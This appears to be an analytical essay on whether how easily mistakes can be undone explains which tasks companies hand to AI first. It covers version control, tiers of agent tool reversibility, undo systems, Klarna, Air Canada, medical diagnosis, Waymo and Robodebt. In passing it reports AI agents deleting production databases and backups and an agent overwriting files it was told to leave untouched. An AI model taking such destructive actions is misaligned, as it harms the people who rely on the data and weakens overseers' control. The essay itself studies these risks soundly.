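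Undoing a change also gets harder as colleagues build on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with small files, a database and Git, the most widely used version control system. Undoing a fresh commit normally restored everything they measured. But if a colleague had since added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's mistake in place. In all eight tests that included a later edit to a file, restoring a saved copy erased that edit. Merging the versions kept a later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve the conflict if both edits were on the same line. So slow detection makes repairs harder (a higher R) and also increases the share of errors that people miss.

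### Other reasons for software's lead

According to the verifiability explanation, software came first because people can check code by running it, whereas a lawyer can't test whether a contract holds that way. AI companies can also run code during training and reward a model when its code passes a set of tests.

Training data may matter just as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes the early use of language models in software to code's structure and the large amount of it available for training. On that account, AI was used in software first because it was good at writing code, and the ease of undoing mistakes was helpful but not the main reason.

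Software work is also fully digital, so an agent can do every step without hands. This explains why software is ahead of plumbing, but not why it is ahead of payroll or invoicing, which are largely digital too.

Finally, the people who develop AI are programmers. They notice when a model writes bad code, they know what a good coding tool should do, and they benefit from having one. This would give software a head start even if programmers couldn't undo their mistakes. It explains less convincingly why the lead would last, since AI companies now have strong commercial reasons to sell to every other profession.

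The timing slightly favors the other explanations over recoverability. GitHub Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model, came out in June 2022 and suggested code as the developer typed. Developers could reject a suggestion with a keystroke, as they could in an email program, so version control added little. Recoverability should matter more for agents that edit files themselves, which spread from early 2025, and for agents like the one GitHub introduced in May 2025, which works alone until it has a pull request to show. By then software already had a lead of almost three years.

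Advice to managers tends to combine the explanations. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, recommends giving agents tasks that are "bounded, observable, reversible, and supported by objective checks". A company that followed this advice would hand over programming early, but nobody could tell from that choice which of the four conditions had led to it.

### Four changes to the same program

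Comparing tasks within software removes some of these rival explanations. Suppose a company considers letting an agent edit a branch, release a new version to production, migrate a database (change how it stores its data) and change access rights. All four tasks are digital and familiar to AI developers, and models are trained on plenty of examples of each. The simplicity view also predicts the wrong order, since an edit to a branch can take days, while a single line can delete a column of customer data or make a stranger an administrator.

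Some of these four actions are much easier to undo than others. Anyone can discard a branch. A company can roll back a release, but as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, reverting a file on one's own computer doesn't retract a release that has already gone out. Deleting a column destroys its values unless there is a backup. An administrator can withdraw access rights in seconds, but the stranger keeps anything already copied.

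Waghmare and Sufi turned such differences into a scale for agents' tools. They rated 536 tools built on the Model Context Protocol and proposed a rule for each level:

| Level | Example | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading from a database | Act freely |
| Restorable | Saving a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
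| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Overwriting database entries | Never act alone |

The ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with an AI assistant's help and gave 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The rules are proposals, so they show what two researchers consider prudent rather than what companies allow.

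When a developer assigns a task to GitHub's unattended agent, the agent edits the code, runs tests and saves its commits to a draft pull request. The developer then decides whether to merge it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang note that agents of this type can't publish a release directly. An agent may therefore work on a branch for hours without approval but has to stop well before production, as the recoverability view predicts.

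Ease of undoing mistakes explains less well why the agent stops before merging its work. People can usually reverse a merge with one command, so if recoverability were the only concern, the agent could merge the code and stop before the release. Stopping before the merge makes more sense if the main concern is whether the code is good or who is responsible for it. In companies where merging automatically triggers a release, though, the agent can't merge the code without also releasing it.

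The Model Context Protocol, which many agents' tools depend on, also makes it hard for companies to base approval on recoverability. Developers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they can't mark whether an undo exists, who can use it or how long it remains available. When Waghmare and Sufi derived levels from these marks, 118 of 481 tools got a different level than in their own draft. For 41 tools, only the marks would make an agent ask for approval, and for 20, only the draft would.

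Severity also varies across the four changes, because giving a stranger access does far more damage than a bad edit on a branch. A more informative comparison would be between a test database with no backup, where a mistake is hard to undo but does little harm, and a production database backed up every minute, where a mistake could do great harm but is easy to undo. Many companies probably give agents more freedom in the test database, which would mean that severity matters more to them than how easily a mistake can be undone. Agents have deleted a few production databases, so some companies have given them access to those too.

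### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

If code is easy to undo, companies that adopt AI quickly might be expected to undo a lot of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

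AI may not account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly over the period, with no sign of a surge in bad code that people had to take back. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests of all kinds grew by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate.

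A revert rate can hide a lot, though. It is roughly

a × q × v

where a is the share of changes with a fault, q is the detection rate and v is the share of detected faults that people fix by reverting the change. Suppose that before AI, 4% of changes had a fault and people caught 75% of them, so they caught faults in 3% of changes and missed them in 1%. If AI raises the share with faults to 6% and people catch only half, they still catch faults in 3% of changes. With v unchanged, the revert rate stays the same, but three times as many faults go unnoticed.

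Something similar could have happened here. At this company, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes across 224 organisations. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and it is not well known how many faults they catch.

Programmers also fix many faults by writing a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to write a bug fix than a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge in new faults. A revert rate also doesn't measure the damage done before the revert, so a misspelt button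 counts as much as a day of wrong prices.

One comparison in the study counts against the idea that the undo command explains why software came first. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022. In older ones the rise was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The company kept old and new code under the same kind of version control, so something else must explain the difference. AI may work less well on the company's older code, much of which is in a different programming language. Faults in that code may also take longer to show up or affect more customers. If so, the ease of recovering from mistakes, beyond reverting the code, could still play a part.

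### From written code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

The gap could mean that people limit their use of AI at the step that is harder to undo. If so, most of the gain should disappear at release. The table shows the gain at each stage for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside a developer. The middle column comes from a model explained below.

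| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, model | Agents alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting value | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

For the agents, most of the decline comes early, while version control can still undo everything. The last step only reduces the gain from 26% to 20%. But AI tends to write wordy code, which inflates the first rows, and the number of projects someone works on isn't really a step towards a release. Without the lines, files and projects, commits grow by a factor of 2.09, pull requests by 1.65 and releases by 1.20, and nearly 60% of the decline (on a logarithmic scale) falls between the pull request and the release. Caution about irreversible steps may explain some of this, but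 reviewing, testing and deciding what is worth publishing also happen at that stage.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang blame human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and the human effort stays the same, output at this stage grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

where θ measures how much the stage depends on the previous one, and ρ is negative when extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The values that best fit autocomplete are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. Starting from the 228% gain in lines of code and applying the formula five times gives the middle column, which ends at 9% for releases.

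The model applies the same two values at every stage, so it reproduces the small gain in releases without treating a release as harder to undo than a commit. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang chose the values to fit these same numbers and the release estimate is imprecise. Still, it shows that the gap between code and releases can be explained without differences in how easily mistakes are undone.

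Tool makers may still have considered how easily mistakes can be undone when they built unattended agents that can't publish releases, but the study has no evidence about their reasons. Because these agents add to commits but not to releases, their design contributes to the gap between 180% for commits and 30% for releases.

### Building undo in order to hand work over

Programmers had version control and backups long before language models, so they didn't adopt these tools in order to use AI. That makes software a fairer test of whether ease of undoing mistakes predicts early AI use than fields where companies add ways to undo mistakes because they want to automate. But since 2024, developers have been building undo systems specifically for agents.

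In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented GoEx, an early system for undoing an AI agent's actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge what an action did than to approve it beforehand, so an agent should act first and let its user undo the result. For requests to online services, GoEx looks for a matching reverse action in a list, such as deleting a message after sending it, and has a language model write one if the list has none. For databases, it can hold a change open until the user confirms it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but slows other users down. For files, it uses Git.

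GoEx can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. For these, Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage instead, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. Their stated aim was for agents to work with minimal human supervision, so in this case the wish to hand over work came before the ability to recover from mistakes.

Later systems extended the idea to longer tasks. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM, from 2025, plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, from 2026, keeps a list of what agents have done so that a separate agent can undo it. Companies now sell such protection. Rubrik, a data security company, launched a product that reverses agents' changes to applications and data. Its product chief said in DBTA's *Rubrik Launches 'Industry-First' Agent Rewind Solution to Undo AI Agent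 Mistakes* that it would help businesses adopt agents confidently. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) also describes the risk of an agent deleting a database and its backups. These are sales pitches, but they suggest that vendors expect customers to buy recovery tools so they can use agents.

Undo can also make the AI more successful. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let agents return to any earlier point in a task, restoring both the files and the agent's record of its work, and gave them a note on what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without this system and 87.8% with it. When the system restored the agent's record but not the files, its success rate fell to 43.9%.

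In one task, an agent had to repair a program and catalogue its data while leaving six deliberately broken test files untouched. It chose a wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six. An agent that couldn't undo the mistake tried to recreate the files, but the copies didn't match the originals. The agent that could undo it went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task with the right setting.

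Undo tools lower both the AI's error rate (a) and the loss per error (L) in the hand-over rule. This makes it harder to separate the effect of recoverability from that of capability, because an AI's measured capability depends partly on the undo tools it has. If researchers hold the AI's error rate constant, they also remove some of the effect of recoverability.

The experiment had favourable conditions. A checking program reported which requirement the agents had failed to meet, so they didn't have to notice mistakes unaided. Zhuang and colleagues could restore only files, not requests that had already gone to other services. *Task-State Governance*, a 2026 design for agents that operate ordinary programs, addresses that limit by showing users which steps they can't reverse, such as payments and deleted accounts, to avoid "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

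A small design decision can make an action recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. In Safari, the text was lost if the form saved nothing, but came back in full if the form saved each keystroke on the computer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that how reversible an agent's task is depends on the tools it gets, so whoever sets up the agent partly decides this.

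The ease of undoing mistakes can affect which tasks go to AI first because it can determine whether using AI saves money. Suppose people almost never make mistakes in a payment task, while AI makes them on 1% of payments, at $10,000 per mistake. If handing over the task saves $40 per payment before counting mistakes, the company would lose $60 per payment overall. With a 24-hour hold on payments that cuts the average loss per mistake to $2,000, it would gain $20 per payment. If the hold costs $50,000 to set up, it pays for itself after 2,500 payments.

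The hold was a cause of the hand-over, because the company would have kept the task without it. But before the change, the task would have looked like a poor candidate, and the decision depended on the number of payments, the labour saved and the AI's error rate. Ratings from before the change would therefore understate the importance of recoverability, and ratings from afterwards would exaggerate how well it predicts hand-overs.

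How hard it would be to make a task recoverable might be a better predictor than how recoverable it is today. Code on a branch takes almost no extra work because programmers already have the tools to undo changes. Making a payment recoverable means delaying it, and a confidential record can't be made private again once a stranger has read it.

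## Cases outside software

If companies handed tasks to AI in order of how easily mistakes can be undone, routine customer questions would go early, diagnosis much later, and driving among the last. Customer service and diagnosis have roughly followed that order, but driving hasn't. In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, almost two years before GitHub Copilot came out. Governments have also automated decisions about welfare payments, and the mistakes ruined people. The welfare cases may still fit the recoverability view, because the mistakes harmed claimants rather than the governments that chose to automate.

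### Customer service

In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna began using an assistant built on OpenAI's models for customer chats. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. Payments customers often want to check an order, understand a payment or sort out a refund, according to CX Today. A trained agent needs a few minutes for such a request. After a wrong answer, the customer can usually ask again and the company can correct the account. The work is simple and its mistakes can be undone, so either trait could equally explain why it was handed to AI early.

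Klarna's later change of course is more informative about how easily mistakes can be undone. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna started a pilot with a new kind of remote human agent and promised that customers could always reach a person if they wanted to. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* described this as a significant reversal.

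The reversal was only partial, since Klarna kept the chatbot and changed who handled the remaining inquiries. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of all inquiries, according to CX Dive, and one purpose of the new agents was to replace thousands of outsourced workers. By early 2026 the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, compared with the 700 Klarna had claimed in 2024.

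Klarna could fix most individual mistakes easily, but it took about 15 months to say publicly that quality had suffered. A badly wrong answer leads to a complaint, but customers who keep getting slightly worse answers may shop elsewhere, and the company may never learn why. Klarna reported that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the assistant's launch, which could mean that the assistant solved more problems at the first attempt or that some customers stopped asking.

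Much of the harm from mistakes also fell on customers. If 5% of the 2.3 million chats went wrong and each wasted 20 minutes of a customer's time, customers would lose about 38,000 hours a month. Klarna would lose no money from this unless customers left. The 5% and the 20 minutes are invented, but they show how mistakes can cost a company little even when the total harm is large.

A case against Air Canada put a price on one such mistake. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts. Airline staff later told Moffatt that this was wrong. Moffatt claimed the difference in price, $880. Law360 reports that Air Canada blamed Moffatt for not following the proper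 procedure, and in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about $812, including interest and fees. (The conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program.)

Air Canada could have undone this mistake in minutes by paying the refund, but Moffatt needed more than a year and a legal case to undo it. If only one in a hundred misinformed passengers sued and won the same amount, a wrong answer would cost the airline about $8 on average, plus its legal work, while each of the other passengers would lose several hundred dollars. An airline that considered only its own costs could tolerate a very unreliable chatbot. The ruling raises the expected cost only slightly, because small-claims decisions of this kind don't bind other courts and few people sue over a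 few hundred dollars.

Customer service is still among the areas where companies most readily replace people with AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Nine of these companies had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

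### Diagnosis and prescriptions

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which questions to ask and tests to order. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could use textbooks and search the web were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

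On the hardest cases, AI is wrong 17% of the time and the physicians 64%. Taken at face value, these numbers reverse the effect of recoverability in the hand-over rule. Because AI makes fewer mistakes than people, the case for using it is stronger when mistakes are harder to undo. Doctors still make the diagnoses, even though using the AI would prevent an average of $4,700 in losses on each of these cases if a missed diagnosis costs $10,000 on average.

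One explanation is that the physicians in the study were the wrong comparison. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports TechCrunch's objection that they were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or whole teams handle such cases in real hospitals. If a team of specialists were right 90% of the time, the AI would be 7 percentage points less accurate than the people it replaced, and using it would add $700 of losses per case. Nobody knows how accurate specialists are on these cases, so it is uncertain whether using the AI would reduce or increase losses.

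The lack of reference material matters less. In an earlier version of the test, from 2025, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. In the new study, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, so references closed less than a quarter of the gap to the AI.

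All of this took place in a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A case from a journal has a known answer and organized notes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If doctors there keep the final decision, the hospital can learn how often the AI is right without exposing patients to its mistakes, much as a company can by running AI in parallel with its staff.

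Better evidence may not be enough, because some missed diagnoses cost hospitals more than others. When a doctor misses a rare disease, the patient may never find out, and a court may decide that any reasonable doctor would have missed it too. When an AI system misses it, a lawyer can point to a record of what the system considered and to the hospital's decision to rely on it. Suppose a human miss costs the hospital $1,000 on average and an AI miss $5,000. The AI's mistakes would then cost the hospital $850 per case, compared with $640 for the doctors' mistakes, even though the AI makes only about a quarter as many. The professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed worried about this kind of liability, and legal requirements for human oversight add to the pressure to keep a doctor in charge.

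Diagnostic errors also vary in how easily they can be corrected. If antibiotics don't help a patient with suspected pneumonia, the doctor can reconsider after a few days, but a patient with undetected sepsis may be dead by then. If the ease of undoing mistakes predicts which tasks are handed to AI first, we would expect AI to start diagnosing slow, correctable conditions by itself well before fast ones. Comparing conditions would test this better than treating diagnosis as a single task.

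Prescription renewals come closer to such a test. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The programme covered about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI could renew prescriptions in that class without prior approval.

A renewal is simple, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it for months. Many mistakes can be caught by a pharmacist or at the next appointment. Both views therefore predict that renewals would go to AI before diagnosis. The pilot's exclusions are more informative. At launch, it left out painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectable drugs. Renewing an ADHD drug takes about as long as renewing one for blood pressure, and much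 of the difference is in what can go wrong, because patients can misuse the drug or sell it. So Utah chose its exclusions by consequences rather than difficulty. It is harder to tell whether Utah was considering how severe the harm could be or whether it could be undone, because an opioid overdose is severe and a pill that someone has sold can't be recovered either.

The review of 250 renewals was a modest safeguard. If doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. They would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 renewals. A review of this size makes sense for drugs where a rare mistake does limited harm, which fits the exclusions. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for its AI, so it and its insurer bore part of the cost of mistakes.

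### Driverless taxis

Driving is the hardest case for the claim that tasks with recoverable mistakes are handed to AI first. A mistake can kill someone within a second, and a passenger can't review a driving decision before it takes effect. Engineers took more than a decade to build a car that could drive itself, but Waymo's cars gave more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

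The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. Because AI makes fewer mistakes than people in this case, the hand-over rule reverses here too, and the harm that crashes do becomes a reason to use AI.

This fits the reversal, but it doesn't prove that severe crashes sped up the adoption of driverless taxis. Waymo could have invested to save drivers' wages, even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Showing the reversal would require finding companies that chose AI first for the routes or hours where crashes do the most damage.

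The 82% is also Waymo's own figure, and it covers injuries of any severity. The US has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles at the average human rate. That is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths, which are the least recoverable outcome.

Recoverability helps explain how Waymo reached driverless service. For years the company kept a trained person behind the wheel who could take over, so most of the software's mistakes led to a sudden takeover instead of a crash. This in effect made driving mistakes recoverable while the system was still worse than people, and Waymo removed the safeguard later. The claim that AI is first given tasks whose mistakes are easy to undo fits the testing period fairly well but fits the driverless service badly.

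Waymo opened freeways to public driverless rides only in November 2025, five years after it opened the city streets of Phoenix. Freeway driving is simpler in most respects, since there are no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars, so if simplicity alone decided the order, freeways would have come first. But a driverless car that can't handle a situation can stop on a side street and wait for help, while stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. People also crash less often per mile on freeways, so AI has to meet a higher standard there and drive more test miles to show that it does. The delay counts against the view that AI is given the simplest tasks first, but it doesn't show how much was due to the difficulty of recovering from mistakes, their severity or the difficulty of proving safety.

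On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, so an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how they behave in rare situations that could affect many of them at once. But the company could withdraw them from every freeway almost immediately. The decision to hand over freeway driving was therefore reversible, even though crashes weren't, and that probably made it easier for regulators to allow it.

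Waymo also bears a larger share of the consequences of its mistakes than Klarna or Air Canada do. It operates the cars, so it faces the claims after a crash, and it can lose its permission to operate after a serious one. Pedestrians still suffer injuries that no settlement can undo. But the company has strong reasons to keep the software off the road until it drives well, and the order in which it started driving on different kinds of road suggests that it acted on those reasons.

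### Public benefits

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated online compliance programme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The case shows what an organisation may automate when other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. It isn't evidence of what people hand over to language models, because the system used simple arithmetic instead of AI.

The system compared the income that people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. Where the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose the job and then honestly report no income while on benefits. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every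 fortnight on benefits, and bill them.

Under the older procedure, staff looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for records. With Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from several years before. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

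For many recipients, these mistakes were nearly impossible to reverse. A refund four years later doesn't undo the loans people took out or the months they spent in fear of debt collectors. The royal commission into Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives. Its 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

For the government, a wrong debt looked very different. Suppose the average false claim was for A$2,000, 60% of people simply paid, and the other 40% had the claim cancelled after a dispute that took A$200 of staff time. The average cost of a mistake to the agency would then be

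0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 2,000 = −A$1,120

so each mistake brought in money. With a negative loss per error, the hand-over rule sets no upper limit on the error rate that an agency can tolerate. I don't need to assume that anybody wanted false debts for this to matter. An agency that counts all the money it collects as savings has little financial reason to look for mistakes.

People who received false debts began complaining within months, but they couldn't stop the system. The officials who could stop it did so only in late 2019, when a court case was about to test its legality. A mistake counts as caught in time only if someone who can repair it learns of it and has a reason to act.

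The government eventually refunded the money, added A$112 million under the 2021 settlement and agreed to a further A$475 million in 2025. If its officials had expected those costs in 2015, Robodebt would have looked like a bad deal. Their decision seems to have depended on the cost they foresaw, which was much lower than the actual cost.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a weaker example of the same thing. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised it for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. But people still examined the claims that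 the model selected. The large repayments followed from a harsh reading of the law that officials and courts had chosen, so they would have been possible without automation.

### Recoverable for whom

These cases suggest that the recoverability view should redefine L, the loss per error, as the loss the decision-maker expects to bear. This includes lawsuits and lost customers but not losses to other people. The table compares the cases on that basis.

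| Task | Difficulty for a person | Undoing a mistake, for those affected | Undoing it, for the decision-maker | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's customer chats | Minutes | Usually easy, but takes time | Cheap | Mostly, since 2024 |
| Renewing common prescriptions | Minutes | Depends on the drug | Partly insured | In a Utah pilot, from 2026 |
| Diagnosing very hard cases | Years of training | Often impossible | Expensive | No |
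| Driving a taxi | Months of practice | Often impossible | Expensive | In some cities, since 2020 |
| Claiming back Australian benefits | Simple arithmetic, but slow to check | Often impossible | Seemed cheap | 2015 to 2019 |

Predictions based on how easily the people affected can recover from mistakes are wrong for both driving and Robodebt. Using how easily the decision-maker can recover instead gives the right prediction for Robodebt, and driving is less puzzling because Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Task simplicity also predicts the cases fairly well, with driving as the main exception. These five cases were chosen because they are awkward, so they can't settle which explanation is better overall.

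Someone can make the amended view fit any hand-over by arguing afterwards that mistakes must have caused the decision-maker little loss. To prevent this, researchers would have to estimate those losses beforehand. They could use insurance premiums, which outside insurers set based on the claims they expect. If two hospitals considered the same AI system and one faced a much higher premium for using it, the amended view predicts that this hospital would wait longer to adopt it, even though a mistake would hurt patients equally at both.

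### What 58 companies automated

Companies' own accounts give some idea of how they make such decisions. In November 2026, Anthropic interviewed 58 companies, all Claude customers chosen for variety, so their answers don't represent businesses in general. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) therefore treats the results as a signal.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that interviewers could classify around 100 pieces of software that people had built with AI. About 80% of these automated tasks previously done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes and chasing documents. These tasks are simple, and most mistakes in them are easy to correct. Companies kept people on code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Both views predict this division, as does the view that AI is first given the work it does well.

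Companies mostly cited benefits as their reasons for using AI. According to 虎嗅网, 55% of uses with a clear benefit raised output and 19% cut costs. These benefits don't explain why a company would start with meeting notes instead of contracts.

Neely reports that one company had an AI agent check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. How easily the company can undo a wrong approval depends on the document. It can reclaim the money from an expense claim the next month, but a contract may bind it for years.

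The staffing decisions fit a preference for choices that a company can undo. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. A company that leaves a post empty can fill it later if the AI doesn't work well enough, but one that dismisses an experienced employee loses that person's knowledge and may have to pay severance. Cutting outsourced work is also easy to reverse. Neely instead suggests that companies favor hiring freezes because they need no announcement and provoke no resistance. Both explanations could be true, and the interviews don't distinguish between them.

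AI use can also shift work onto colleagues. According to 虎嗅网, some heavy users of AI sent colleagues long AI-written messages that took seconds to produce and more than ten minutes to understand, a habit that one workplace called "Claude grenades". Like Air Canada, but on a much smaller scale, the senders had handed over a task whose mistakes did them little harm.

Some companies took tasks back from AI for reasons that had little to do with mistakes. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), describes companies that built working automation and then shelved it because of staff resistance, an uneven division of work or a lack of support. One law firm returned to its old process after employees objected. Faisal lists job insecurity and fear of surveillance among the causes of such resistance, and making mistakes easier to undo would address neither.

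## What incident records show about undoing AI mistakes

Incident records focus on AI mistakes, which companies seldom discuss at length in interviews. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, an archive run by human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. AI companies also disclose some of their own systems' failures.

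### How a mistake gets into the records

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other source, and its editors decide whether to create an entry. They look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or near harm, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The OECD's monitor is almost automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models pick out incidents and hazards from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. AI companies search their own logs and choose what to publish.

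The database's rules leave out many mistakes that people or safeguards dealt with in time. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. They also exclude a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

Some harmless failures do get recorded. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes an outage that stopped people from uploading files to ChatGPT. It reports that OpenAI restored the service after about four hours, with no harm beyond inconvenience. The AI Incident Database would normally reject such a case.

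Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without a failure. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using incident counts to compare the safety of systems. They also expect the database to over-represent spectacular events, prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language news.

These biases can make mistakes look much harder to undo than they are. Suppose AI agents make a million mistakes a month, and people quickly undo 99% of them while the rest are permanent. If one in 100,000 of the undone mistakes and one in 100 of the permanent ones reach a database, it gains about 10 entries for undone mistakes and 100 for permanent ones. About 91% of its entries would then describe permanent damage, although only 1% of mistakes were permanent.

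AI companies are better placed to calculate error rates because their logs also cover successful uses. But a log may record that an agent deleted a file and not whether the user had a backup.

### Who records recovery

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) listed reversibility among the dimensions of harm that a reporting system could cover. A year later, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) set out 29 criteria. Severity is compulsory, but there is no question about whether the harm can be reversed or when anyone noticed it. The closest is an optional question about actions taken, with "remediation" as one possible answer.

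The AI Incident Database's standard form has no field for whether anyone repaired a mistake or when someone discovered it. Editors can mention a repair in the description or attach it as a response, and they date each incident by when it happened. The database also hosts several more detailed classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none covers the whole collection. A newer tool on the database's website uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident's harms. Like O*NET's Consequence of Error score, that rating would not show whether anyone could undo the damage.

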